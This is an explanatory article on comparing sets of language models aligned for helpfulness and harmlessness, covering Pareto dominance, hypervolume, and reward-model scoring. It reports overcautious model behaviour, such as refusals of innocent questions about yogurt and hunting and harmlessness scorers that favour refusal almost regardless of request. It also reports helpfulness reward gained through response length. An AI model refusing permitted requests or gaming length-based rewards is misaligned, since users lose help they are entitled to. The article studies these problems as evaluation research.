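# Comparing sets of aligned language models on helpfulness and harmlessness

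## What is compared, and when one set is plainly better

Multi-objective alignment is the training of language models towards several goals at once, when improving on one goal tends to worsen performance on another. The most familiar pair of goals is helpfulness (doing what the user needs) and harmlessness (not causing or assisting harm). Many methods produce a set of models, or one steerable model with many settings, that each balance the goals differently. To decide which of two methods is better, researchers have every member of both sets answer the same prompts, score the answers with other models, and compare the two sets' scores. Sometimes one set is better on any reasonable view, but more often the verdict depends on how the researchers scored the answers, put the helpfulness and harmlessness scores on a common scale, and weighed one goal against the other.

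### Two goals that conflict

Much of the work on helpfulness and harmlessness goes back to two papers from the AI company Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate human judgements on the two goals and left the meaning of both words largely to the people judging. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary text tasks and, at each turn of the conversation, chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour (known as red teaming), for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more *harmful* of two responses. In these data, a harmless response is therefore little more than the one a crowdworker did not choose as more harmful. The judgements were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers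 only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The goals conflict because some requests are harmful, so a more useful answer does more damage. Refusing, on the other hand, is nearly always safe. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the second Anthropic paper, points out that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. Many prompts fall between these extremes. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants to lower their taxes. Advice on evading tax would help but is illegal, while advice to move to a country with lower taxes is harmless but impractical for most people.

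The conflict also shows up in measurements. In the earlier paper, Bai and colleagues found that scoring models trained on only one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other. Some of their early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their explanation is that a model can score very well on red-teaming prompts just by recognising and declining them, which is easier to learn than being useful.

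How severe the conflict looks depends partly on the labels and on the size of the models. Because the red-teaming crowdworkers picked the worse response each time, the data contained little guidance on how to answer a bad request well. The later paper addressed this by training an assistant to explain its objections instead of evading the question. When the earlier team multiplied the weight on harmlessness data by ten, a scoring model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while one with 52 billion lost 1.5%.

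A steerable model can show the trade-off on a single prompt. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) asked their model, MAESTRO, which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, geese, turkeys and several more, and added that hunting is an exciting way to spend time outdoors. With the weight split evenly, it gave a similar list and told the user to check local laws and carry the right licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it apologised and said that it could not answer. Many readers would call the second answer the most helpful of the three, which suggests that "helpfulness" scores can differ from what people ordinarily mean by the word.

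### Scores from pairwise judgements

The scores come from reward models. A reward model is a model trained on human or AI judgements that gives a number to a response to a prompt. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) People find it hard to rate a response on an absolute scale and fairly easy to say which of two they prefer, so the training data usually consist of pairs. To get from pairs to numbers, researchers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $r(x,a)$ for the score of response $a$ to prompt $x$. The formula gives the probability that a judge prefers $a$ to $b$ as

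$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log P$ over all the pairs in the data.

The formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so pairwise training does not determine the absolute level of the scores. A difference of two points means that about 88% of choices would favor the higher-scoring response, not that judges found it much better. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers indicate how strong a preference was, but they used this information only to drop the weakest preferences and counted each remaining comparison equally. A small improvement that everyone notices can therefore produce a larger score difference than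 a big one on which judges disagree.

### How a method comes to offer a set

Suppose there are two reward models, one for each goal. A user's priorities are expressed as preference weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one and represent how much the user cares about each goal. The most direct method, multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF), trains a model on the weighted sum of the two rewards and repeats the whole run for each new set of weights. This takes a lot of compute. In one test by Lee and colleagues, MORLHF needed eleven runs and about 102 GPU hours to cover eleven weightings, while MAESTRO needed about 9 GPU hours.

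Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, cut the cost to one run per objective. They train one specialist for each reward, both from the same starting model, and then average the specialists' parameters:

$$\theta(w) = w\,\theta_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Varying $w$ from 0 to 1 produces any number of intermediate models without further training. An average of two networks is not guaranteed to behave like a sensible compromise between them. Rame and colleagues take as a working hypothesis that it does, which held up across their experiments, and they link this to the networks' shared starting point.

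Other methods train one model that accepts the weights as an input. Rewards-in-Context (2024) writes the scores of each training response into the prompt, fine-tunes the model on these examples, and later converts a user's weights into target scores. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) feeds the weights into a small block of added parameters in every layer. MAESTRO takes the weights as plain text at the start of the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), and its training keeps shifting towards the weights on which the current model performs worst.

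HaM, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, jointly trains several models, five by default, that share a network but have separate output layers. Training maximises the set's hypervolume, which is roughly the area of score space the set covers. The models are not assigned weights for helpfulness and harmlessness. The user looks at the alternatives and picks one, so measures that depend on requested weights do not apply directly to such a set.

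### Dominance between models

The comparison represents each model by a score vector, which contains its average score on each objective over a fixed set of prompts. Scores are listed here in the order (helpfulness, harmlessness), and higher is better. Averaging hides differences between prompts, so a model that is mildly cautious on every prompt can have the same average harmlessness as one that is impeccable on most prompts and dangerous on a few. Score vectors are therefore suited to people who care about average outcomes. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) note that people sometimes care instead about each single outcome, and that the two concerns can call for different solutions.

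One score vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. For example, (4, 4) dominates (3, 3.5), so anyone who wants higher scores on both objectives will prefer it, whatever their priorities. Neither (3, 3.5) nor (3.5, 3) dominates the other. Hayes and colleagues describe the result as a partial ordering, in which some pairs can be ranked only with further information about how to prioritise the objectives.

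The Pareto front is the set of attainable score vectors that no other attainable vector dominates. Nobody knows this front for a language model, because a better training recipe might always push it outwards, so Rame and colleagues define it relative to a given training procedure. Researchers work with the measured front, which is the undominated part of a particular set of models.

### Dominance between sets

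Dominance also applies to sets of models. Set X dominates set Y if, for every vector in Y, X contains one that is at least as high on both objectives, and the same does not hold with X and Y exchanged. X is then plainly better, because whichever member of Y a user likes best, X has one that suits them at least as well.

Under this definition, adding a member to a set can never make the set worse, so a method tested at twenty settings has an advantage over one tested at five. The definition also assumes that users find the member that suits them. But users of a steerable model get whatever it returns for the weights they enter, which may be a different member.

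Now take two small sets, with points given as (helpfulness, harmlessness):

- A = {(1, 5), (5, 1)}
- B = {(3, 3.5), (3.5, 3)}

Set A contains two specialists, one very safe but nearly useless and the other very helpful but barely safe. Set B contains two models that compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness. Neither set dominates the other. To dominate B, A would need a model that scores at least 3 on helpfulness and at least 3.5 on harmlessness, but its first model scores too low on helpfulness and its second too low on harmlessness. To dominate A, B would need a model that scores 5 on harmlessness, and its highest harmlessness score is 3.5. If A gained a third model at (4, 4), A would dominate B, because that model beats both members of B.

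Users who weigh helpfulness and harmlessness differently will disagree about A and B, and neither side is mistaken. Someone who cares only about helpfulness will prefer A, since they can get 5 from it and only 3.5 from B. Someone who weighs the two goals equally will prefer B, because either of its members gives them 3.25, while either member of A gives them 3.

The same thing happens with any two sets when neither covers the other. Suppose X has a member $x$ that no member of Y matches on both goals. A user who needs at least the scores of $x$, and does not care about anything beyond that, finds a suitable model only in X. If Y also has a member that no member of X matches, a second user who needs at least that member's scores finds a suitable model only in Y. Neither user would object to a higher score, but they rank the sets in opposite orders. Any rule that declares a winner must contradict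 one of these rankings, so it needs an assumption beyond the scores, such as which weights users have or which region of the score space counts.

### Why fronts usually cross

Any two fronts that cross are in the same situation as A and B. One can see this by fixing a minimum level of helpfulness and finding the best harmlessness among the models in each set that meet it.

| Helpfulness of at least | Best harmlessness in A | Best harmlessness in B |
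|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | none |

A is ahead in the first row, B in the next two, and A again in the last. On a chart, these values form two staircases that cross twice. One set dominates the other only if its staircase lies on or above the other's everywhere, so a single real crossing means that neither set dominates.

This requirement is hard to meet because the winning set has to match its rival's most helpful model, match its most harmless one, and fall short nowhere in between. With two objectives, Lee and colleagues evaluate each method at eleven settings, so a set has to meet eleven conditions, and failing one is enough to rule it out. Methods also differ in where they do well. Lee and colleagues trained their own model with several fixed ways of sampling the preference weights. When the sampling favoured balanced weights, the front for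 humour and helpfulness collapsed, and sampling near the extremes restored it. For harmlessness and helpfulness, however, balanced sampling was the best of the fixed choices. A method that concentrates on the extremes would probably produce a set like A, and one that concentrates on the middle would probably produce a set like B.

One set sometimes dominates another in practice. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO dominated Rewards-in-Context and Panacea across the whole range of weights on their assistant tasks. They claim only comparable results against Bone Soups, a refinement of Rewarded Soups, for humour and helpfulness. On a summarisation task, the two reward models scored responses almost independently of each other, so there was little trade-off, and many settings were dominated by others.

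### From charts to indicators

Anthropic's 2022 papers did not give a single summary number for a set of models. The researchers had crowdworkers choose between two models' responses and converted the win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. *Constitutional AI* then plotted harmlessness against helpfulness, with one point for each stage of training. Bai and colleagues concluded from the chart that their new models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, which is an informal claim of dominance, judged by eye. They noted that only differences between the scores are meaningful. They also noted that the evaluators were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, and that this narrowed the harmlessness gap between the older models.

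Researchers in multiobjective optimisation faced the problem of comparing sets long before it arose for aligned language models. Their evolutionary algorithms typically return a set that approximates the whole Pareto-optimal set. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, reported that the most popular way to compare these approximations was to give each one several numbers reflecting different aspects of its quality. A quality indicator is a function that assigns such a number to one set or a pair of sets.

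Rame and colleagues were early to use hypervolume on language models. They reported it in an inverted form, as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news summaries, the more compute-intensive method, with one training run per weighting, scored 0.340 and Rewarded Soups scored 0.367. On summaries of Reddit posts, Rewarded Soups did better, with 1.176 against 1.186. A year later, Zhong and colleagues reported four indicators: hypervolume, the inner product measure (the average weighted score of the model returned for each requested weighting), and two measures of how the points are spaced. Lee and colleagues keep the first two and add two for the preference that a method serves worst. Hypervolume and the inner product measure can rank A and B differently.

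## Building the score table: prompts, settings and scorers

Every indicator starts from a table with one row for each response and one column for each scorer. To fill it, researchers choose the prompts and each method's settings, generate the responses and run the scorers on them. Averaging the rows for one setting gives that setting's score vector.

The score table can become large. Lee and colleagues compare six methods at eleven settings. One of their datasets, BeaverTails, is a collection of safety-related prompts with separate human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its test set has about 3,000 prompts, so running every method at every setting on all of them would require about 198,000 responses. Each choice of prompts, settings and scorers can change which set of models is judged better.

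### Which prompts to use

Most comparisons need both harmful and harmless requests, because harmful requests alone cannot show which models refuse reasonable questions, and harmless ones alone cannot show which models assist with harm. The result then depends on the proportion of each.

Suppose that the scores of sets A and B are averages over equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and that the separate averages are as follows, again in the order (helpfulness, harmlessness):

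| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe specialist | (1, 6) | (1, 4) | (1, 5) |
| A, helpful specialist | (5, −2) | (5, 4) | (5, 1) |
| B, first model | (3, 3) | (3, 4) | (3, 3.5) |
| B, second model | (3, 2) | (4, 4) | (3.5, 3) |

On harmless prompts alone, A dominates B, because A's helpful specialist gives the best answers and can do no damage. With an equal mix of harmless and harmful prompts, neither set dominates. A user who weighs the two goals equally prefers B when harmful prompts make up between one third and two thirds of the test. Below one third, this user prefers A's helpful specialist, and above two thirds, A's safe specialist. No proportion suits every purpose, so it helps to report results for the two kinds of prompt separately as well as together.

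All models must answer the same prompts. If one method received more harmful requests than another, its averages would shift as they do in the table, even if its models were no different. Shared prompts also matter because pairwise training does not fix the absolute level of a reward model's scores, so one prompt can have higher scores than another for reasons unrelated to quality. When every model answers both prompts, this difference shifts all the averages equally, so the gaps between models stay the same.

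Harmless prompts can also expose a fault in the scorer. Lee and colleagues trained and tested models on HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When the weights favoured harmlessness, the models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a different one penalised them. Lee and colleagues therefore consider BeaverTails the cleaner test, reasoning that its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct. But the question about which animals one can hunt for fun also comes from BeaverTails, and many people would consider a refusal a poor answer to it. Researchers need to check individual prompts before treating refusal as the right response to a whole dataset.

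### How many settings to test

A steerable model has unlimited settings, so researchers test a sample of them. For two objectives, Lee and colleagues use 11 settings, which are pairs of weights from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. For three objectives, they use 13 settings, consisting of the corners of the triangle of possible weights and some points on its edges and inside it. This coverage is much coarser, since steps of 0.1 would require 66 settings.

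The range of weights matters as well as the number. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, a method that trains directly on pairs of responses without a reward model. The paper tests RACO with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, so no model in the comparison puts all its weight on one goal. A test like this would miss both specialists in set A if they appeared only at weights of 0 and 1.

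Evenly spaced weights often produce very unevenly spaced score vectors, as Lee and colleagues note from earlier work on optimisation. Several settings may produce almost the same behaviour, while two other neighbouring settings have a large gap between them.

The sets should also be the same size, because an extra model can raise a set's hypervolume but never lower it. A steerable model tested at eleven settings therefore has an advantage over HaM with its default five models. Extra settings do not automatically raise the inner product measure, but they change how much each kind of user counts.

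The comparison is clearer if every method gets the same number of settings, fixed in advance, and compute is reported separately. This may seem unfair to steerable models, which can add a setting just by generating more responses, while MORLHF needs another training run. But letting each method use as many settings as its compute budget allows would mix the quality of the models with the compute needed to make them. Testing a hundred settings of a steerable model and keeping the best eleven would still give it the advantage of extra settings, partly by selecting lucky scores.

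Tuning needs the same care. Lee and colleagues chose Panacea's learning rate on data that they excluded from the final evaluation. They also left out one step of Bone Soups, because its published code tunes that step on data that overlap with the training set. Leaving it out avoids giving Bone Soups an unfair advantage, but they therefore tested a reduced version of it.

### Generating the responses

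Lee and colleagues limit responses to 128 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 95 English words. A refusal fits easily, but a detailed answer may stop mid-sentence, so the limit mainly affects the helpful end of a front.

Length matters because helpfulness scorers tend to reward it. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, cite earlier evidence that most of the reward gained in training for helpfulness comes from longer responses. In a safety experiment, they use length itself as a stand-in for helpfulness:

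$$\text{helpfulness} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of words}}{120},\,1\right).$$

Under a 128-token limit, a typical response could score at most about 0.8 on this measure. The limit would lower scores more for a method that produces long answers than for one that produces short answers.

Models usually choose each token partly at random, to a degree that researchers can adjust. All methods should use the same setting, or the scores will reflect differences in sampling as well as differences between models. The instructions placed before the prompt also affect the results. When Lee and colleagues removed the text describing each objective from MAESTRO's instructions, the model covered less of the range near the extremes. If a method takes its weights in words, the comparison tests this text along with the model.

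### Averages and whole distributions

Score vectors can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose one model scores 3 on harmlessness for every prompt, and another scores 4 on 90% of prompts and −6 on the remaining 10%. Both average 3, but someone who worries about such failures will prefer the consistent model.

UC-MOA (utility-conditioned multi-objective alignment, 2025) is designed around this concern. It represents users' preferences with utility functions, which convert scores into how much a user values them. The functions always rise with the score but can be nonlinear, so a drop from 0 to −6 can matter far more than a drop from 6 to 0. The aim is to find models whose whole distribution of scores is good.

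For a single objective, there is an exact condition under which one distribution is at least as good for every user of this kind. For each threshold $t$, the share of its scores above $t$ must be at least as large as the other distribution's share:

$$P(R_1 > t) \ge P(R_2 > t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Neither model in the example meets this condition. The consistent model scores above 0 more often, but the other scores above 3.5 more often. Comparing distributions reveals differences that averages hide, but it produces fewer clear winners. It also relies more on scores being comparable across prompts. If reward models give some prompts higher scores for reasons unrelated to quality, a low score may reflect an unusual prompt rather than a bad response.

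Averages remain a reasonable starting point if researchers keep the score of each response. Researchers can then also report the worst results, or the share of responses below a chosen safety threshold. They also need the individual scores to estimate how much of a difference between models is due to chance.

### What kind of number each scorer gives

The usual scorers produce numbers that mean different things:

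| Scorer | Result for each response or pair | Result for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A number with no fixed limits | An average score |
| Classifier | A probability, or a raw score with no fixed limits | An average probability or raw score |
| Rule, such as a word count | A number defined by the rule | An average of that number |
| LLM judge | A choice between two responses | A win rate against a particular opponent |
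| Human comparison | A choice between two responses | A win rate, or an Elo score computed from several |

Lee and colleagues score helpfulness and harmlessness with two reward models based on GPT-2 large, each trained on one half of HH-RLHF. They score humour with the raw output of a classifier. Lu and Jiang instead score harmlessness as one minus the highest probability that a toxicity classifier gives to any of its labels.

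The choice between probabilities and raw scores affects the averages. A common raw score is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it by the same amount from 0.5 to 0.509 adds only 0.04. A model that makes already safe responses slightly safer can therefore look much better in log-odds than in probabilities.

Win rates can also disagree with average reward, because a win rate depends mostly on how often a model is ahead, while the average also reflects the size of each lead. Suppose model X leads model Y by 6 points on 20% of prompts and trails it by 1 point on the other 80%. X's average is 0.4 points higher. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, X wins almost every comparison on the prompts where it leads and about 27% on the rest, for an overall win rate of about 41%.

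Judging both goals at once adds another difficulty, because the verdict already includes a trade-off between them. Chen and colleagues scored BeaverTails responses with a separate judge model for each goal and plotted the fronts. They then prompted GPT-5.1 to choose between RACO's responses and those of two rival methods, putting harmlessness first. With a helpfulness weight of 0.2, the RACO version of Gemma3-4B-Instruct won only 47.6% and 45.8% of comparisons against the two rivals. With a weight of 0.8, it won 54.8% and 63.9%. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the judge's instructions, since their models gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness in those cases. That explanation is plausible, so the win rate cannot settle whether the exchange was worthwhile; a judge told to put helpfulness first might have reached the opposite verdict. To place models on two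 axes, researchers need to have each goal judged separately.

Human comparisons are noisy and raise the same issue of instructions, but they remain the most direct evidence of what people prefer. The main obstacle is the number of comparisons. Six methods at eleven settings yield 66 models and 2,145 possible pairs, so researchers would have to compare each model with a common opponent or test only a few settings.

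### Why each goal needs its own scorer

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied how training one reward model on both kinds of judgement affects its scores. They trained each of six base models, three sizes each from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, separately on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, and both halves together. They used three random seeds for each combination, which gave 54 reward models.

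They then tested how often each reward model gave the highest score to the correct response. The tests came from three public benchmarks, which they divided into 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks. Averaging the accuracies they report for the individual tasks gives:

| Training data | Helpfulness tasks | Harmlessness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 51.3% | 30.5% |
| Harmlessness only | 43.9% | 70.8% |
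| Both | 50.3% | 60.6% |

Some tasks offer two responses and others offer more, so the accuracy expected from guessing varies. The mixed models were nearly as accurate as the helpfulness models on helpfulness tasks, but about ten points less accurate than the harmlessness models on harmlessness tasks.

Tanwar and Atanasova also measure "retention", the share of cases the mixed model got right among those that at least one single-goal model got right. It averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.6225 on harmlessness tasks. It is hard to tell how much loss these figures show, because the two single-goal models often make opposite choices, so one of them may be right only because of its general bias. If the mixed model's successes were unrelated to those of the other two, its retention would equal its accuracy, which was about 0.50 on helpfulness tasks and 0.61 on harmlessness tasks.

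The single-goal models have serious biases of their own. One benchmark contains safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, where the correct choice is to answer. The harmlessness models chose correctly in 5.8% of these cases and the helpfulness models in 91.4%. When the request called for a refusal, the harmlessness models chose correctly in 98.7% of cases and the helpfulness models in 11.5%. The harmlessness models thus preferred refusals almost regardless of the request, which fits the behaviour Lee and colleagues saw in the yogurt example.

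The harmlessness models also did better than the helpfulness models on some helpfulness tasks with deliberately misleading answers, scoring 74% against 23% on one of them. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust. A simpler explanation is that the harmlessness models give low scores to responses that look helpful. On two ordinary tests of helpful answers, they were correct only 16% and 18% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses.

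To find where the conflict arises, the researchers looked for the neurons most active on each kind of data. About half were common to the helpfulness and harmlessness models, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered accuracy by at most about 1.2 points. Replacing the shared neurons' activity with a helpfulness model's tended to move the mixed model's results on harmlessness tasks in the opposite direction from replacing it with a harmlessness model's. The evidence for such a conflict on helpfulness tasks was weak.

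Even when the mixed models made the right choice, their scores clustered closer to zero. An axis based on such a scorer would show smaller differences between the compared models. These were small reward models, and the conflict between the two goals was milder in Bai and colleagues' larger ones. The results still apply closely to comparisons like MAESTRO's, which use GPT-2 reward models trained on the same data. Separate scorers avoid the conflict but keep the biases of single-goal training.

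### Whether the axes can show a trade-off

Before comparing sets, researchers can check whether their two scorers conflict at all. They generate several responses to each prompt, take pairs of responses, and count how often both scorers prefer the same one. With $h$ for helpfulness and $s$ for harmlessness, the scorers agree on responses $a$ and $b$ when

$$\big(h(a)-h(b)\big)\big(s(a)-s(b)\big) > 0.$$

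If the scorers always agree on which of two responses is better, the same response is best on both goals and there is no trade-off. Unrelated scorers agree half the time. If the scorers always disagree, every gain on one goal means a loss on the other.

The responses should come from a model that has not yet been trained on either goal. In an undominated set such as A or B, the model with more helpfulness always has less harmlessness, so its score vectors show complete disagreement by construction. Lee and colleagues ran the check on a model that they had fine-tuned on example responses but not yet trained on any reward:

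| Dataset | Goals | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% |
| HH-RLHF | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% |
| Reddit summaries | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% |

Chen and colleagues report a similar figure for their summarisation data. In 60% of 92,858 pairs, the summary labelled better was also the longer one, so quality and conciseness favoured different summaries.

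Low agreement suggests a trade-off exists, but it does not predict how long the front will be. When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model for summary quality, agreement barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.8%. But MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every setting, and its front shrank to a single point. Even MORLHF's points spread out only slightly.

Scores also need to start far enough below the scale's maximum for improvement to show. Lu and Jiang trained a model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, using their toxicity classifier to measure harmlessness. The average harmlessness score was 0.999 out of 1 both before and after training. Their method, COVER, raises the weight on objectives that do not seem to benefit from training. It increased the harmlessness weight from 0.33 to 2.25 with no visible effect on the score, while helpfulness, measured by word count, rose from 0.39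 to 0.74.

As Lu and Jiang explain, the classifier detects toxic language, not compliance with unsafe requests. Polite instructions for making a weapon could score as harmless. If the classifier gave all four models in A and B a score of 0.999, only their helpfulness scores would differ. A would then dominate B because of its helpful specialist, which is the least safe of the four models.

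## Computing hypervolume and choosing its reference point

Hypervolume is the size of the region of score space that lies below at least one model in a set and above a fixed reference point. With two goals it is an area, and with three it is a volume. Zitzler and Thiele introduced it in 1998 to compare optimisation algorithms, and Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, count it among the most widely used measures of a set's quality. Its value depends on the reference point as well as the models. For sets A and B, lowering the reference point by two points on each axis changes which set has the larger hypervolume.

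### From score vectors to an area

Write $r$ for the reference point and $S$ for the set of score vectors. When higher scores are better, the hypervolume of $S$ is

$$HV_r(S) = \text{area of } \{\,q : r \le q \le p \text{ for some } p \in S\,\},$$

where $q \le p$ means that $q$ is no higher than $p$ on either goal. A model that falls below the reference point on either goal adds nothing.

Each point $q$ in this region represents a pair of minimum requirements, such as "at least 2 on helpfulness and at least 3 on harmlessness", that some model in the set meets. Hypervolume therefore measures how large a range of requirements the set can satisfy. The reference point sets the lowest requirements that count toward the hypervolume.

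With two goals, the calculation takes four steps:

1. Remove every vector that is below the reference point on either goal.
2. Remove every vector that another vector in the set dominates.
3. Sort the rest from most to least helpful. Harmlessness then rises down the list.
4. For each vector, multiply its helpfulness above the reference point by the gain in harmlessness over the previous vector (over the reference point, for the first). Add the results.

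For A and B, the rectangles are:

| Set | Rectangles from (0, 0) | Total | Rectangles from (−2, −2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 1 and 1 × 4 | 9 | 7 × 3 and 3 × 4 | 33 |
| B | 3.5 × 3 and 3 × 0.5 | 12 | 5.5 × 5 and 5 × 0.5 | 30 |

B wins from (0, 0), and A wins from (−2, −2). No model's score has changed.

With three goals, the usual approach is to cut the volume into slices. The program sorts the models by the third goal, computes the area of each slice as above, multiplies it by the slice's thickness and adds up the results. Each further goal typically multiplies the running time by the number of models, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that no efficient exact method is likely to exist for an arbitrary number of goals. Comparisons of language models rarely have more than three goals and a few dozen settings, so the running time is negligible. The choice of method still matters,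 because the textbook alternative of adding and subtracting overlaps goes through every subset of the models, or about 69 billion subsets for 36 settings.

### Why a distant reference point favours extreme models

Suppose that the reference point moves from (0, 0) to $(-u, -v)$. The region grows by a strip of width $u$ on its left, a strip of height $v$ along the bottom, and a small rectangle in the corner. The left strip is as tall as the set's highest harmlessness score, $s_{\max}$, and the bottom strip is as wide as its highest helpfulness score, $h_{\max}$. If all the models lie above (0, 0), the new hypervolume is

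$$HV = HV_{(0,0)} + u\,s_{\max} + v\,h_{\max} + uv.$$

For A this gives $9 + 5u + 5v + uv$, and for B it gives $12 + 3.5u + 3.5v + uv$. A scores higher than B when $u + v$ exceeds 2. At (−1, −1), both sets score 20.

Models in the middle of a front affect only the first term, which does not grow as the reference point moves away. The two strips do grow, so the difference between the sets increasingly depends on them, and the only scores that affect their size are each set's best helpfulness and best harmlessness scores. If the point moves equally far on both axes, the set with the larger sum of these two scores eventually has the larger hypervolume. That sum is 10 for A and 7 for B, so A eventually wins however good B's compromises are, as long as they do not change B's best scores.

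The same explanation can be stated in terms of users' minimum requirements. A distant reference point adds many requirements that are high on one goal and very low on the other. Specialists, unlike compromise models, meet these requirements.

Readers can also use the formula to check whether lowering the reference point would change the winner. Suppose one set has the larger hypervolume from a reference point below all the models. If its best score on each goal is at least as high as its rival's, no lower reference point can reverse the result. If the rival has the higher best score on either goal, the formula shows how far the point has to move before the winner changes. This check works for any two-goal comparison that reports the reference point and each set's hypervolume and best score on each goal.

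### Agreement with dominance, and diminishing returns

The main argument for hypervolume is that if set X dominates set Y, X has the larger hypervolume. Indicators with this property are called strictly Pareto-compliant. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the only ones known are hypervolume and measures built on it.

In *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, Li, Chen and Yao (2020) warn that statistics simpler than hypervolume, such as the mean on each objective, can favour a set that no decision-maker would ever prefer. For example, {(4, 4), (1, 1)} has a mean of 2.5 on each objective and {(3, 3)} has a mean of 3, but anyone offered the first set could choose the model at (4, 4) and be better off. Hypervolume with a reference point of (0, 0) ranks the sets correctly, with 16 for the first and 9 for the second.

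The guarantee holds in full only if the reference point is strictly below every model on every goal. If the reference point is (2, 2), a set containing just (1, 5) scores zero, and so does a set containing just (1, 4), although the first dominates the second. A model exactly level with the reference point on one goal also scores zero, because its rectangle has no width or no height.

Adding models to a set can raise its hypervolume, but the more the set already contains, the less a given new model can add. With the reference point at (0, 0), a model at (4, 4) has a hypervolume of 16 by itself, but it adds only 9 to A and only 3 to A and B combined. This property also helps researchers who need to thin out a large set to match the size of a smaller one. If they repeatedly pick the model that adds the most hypervolume, the result is guaranteed to have at least 63% of the largest hypervolume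 possible for that number of models.

Hypervolume also rewards some positions on the front more than others. On a straight front, it is highest when the models are evenly spaced between two outer models, whose positions depend on the reference point and the ends of the front. On a curved front, according to Li and colleagues, it favours "knee" solutions, the well-balanced compromises where the front bulges outwards. B's models are in such a position relative to A's, but with a distant reference point their advantage is too small to make up for A's better extremes.

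### Stretching, shifting and bending the axes

Changing the units of a score does not change the ranking. If researchers multiply every harmlessness score and the reference point's harmlessness coordinate by ten, both areas become ten times as large. With the reference point at (0, 0), A's area would be 90 and B's would be 120. Adding a constant to every score also preserves the ranking if researchers add it to the reference point too, because every rectangle keeps its size.

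If every score in A and B rises by 2 while the reference point stays at (0, 0), the areas become 33 and 30, the same as if the point had moved to (−2, −2). This matters for reward models because pairwise training does not determine the level of their scores. Two pairs of reward models could agree on every comparison between responses and still produce opposite winners, only because one pair's scores are 2 points higher throughout.

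Other transformations can change the ranking of the sets even if the reference point moves with them. Suppose a new scale for both goals turns 5 into 9 but leaves 0, 1, 3 and 3.5 unchanged. Every model keeps its rank on each goal, so the dominance relations stay the same. But A is now {(1, 9), (9, 1)}, and its hypervolume from (0, 0) is 17, against 12 for B. Converting a classifier's probabilities to log-odds is a practical example of such a transformation.

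This helps reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. Guerreiro and colleagues say that rescaling the objectives does not affect the order of sets. Tu, Gandy and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, say that hypervolume can mislead because it is sensitive to the objectives' scale. The first claim is true of changes of unit and the second of nonlinear changes. Tu and colleagues contrast hypervolume with methods whose results stay the same under any reparameterisation of the objectives. A nonlinear change distorts reward-model scores if they form an interval scale, on which differences have meaning; otherwise, it is an equally good way to write them.

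### Zero, the base model or the worst score

Researchers have placed the reference point in several ways, with different consequences.

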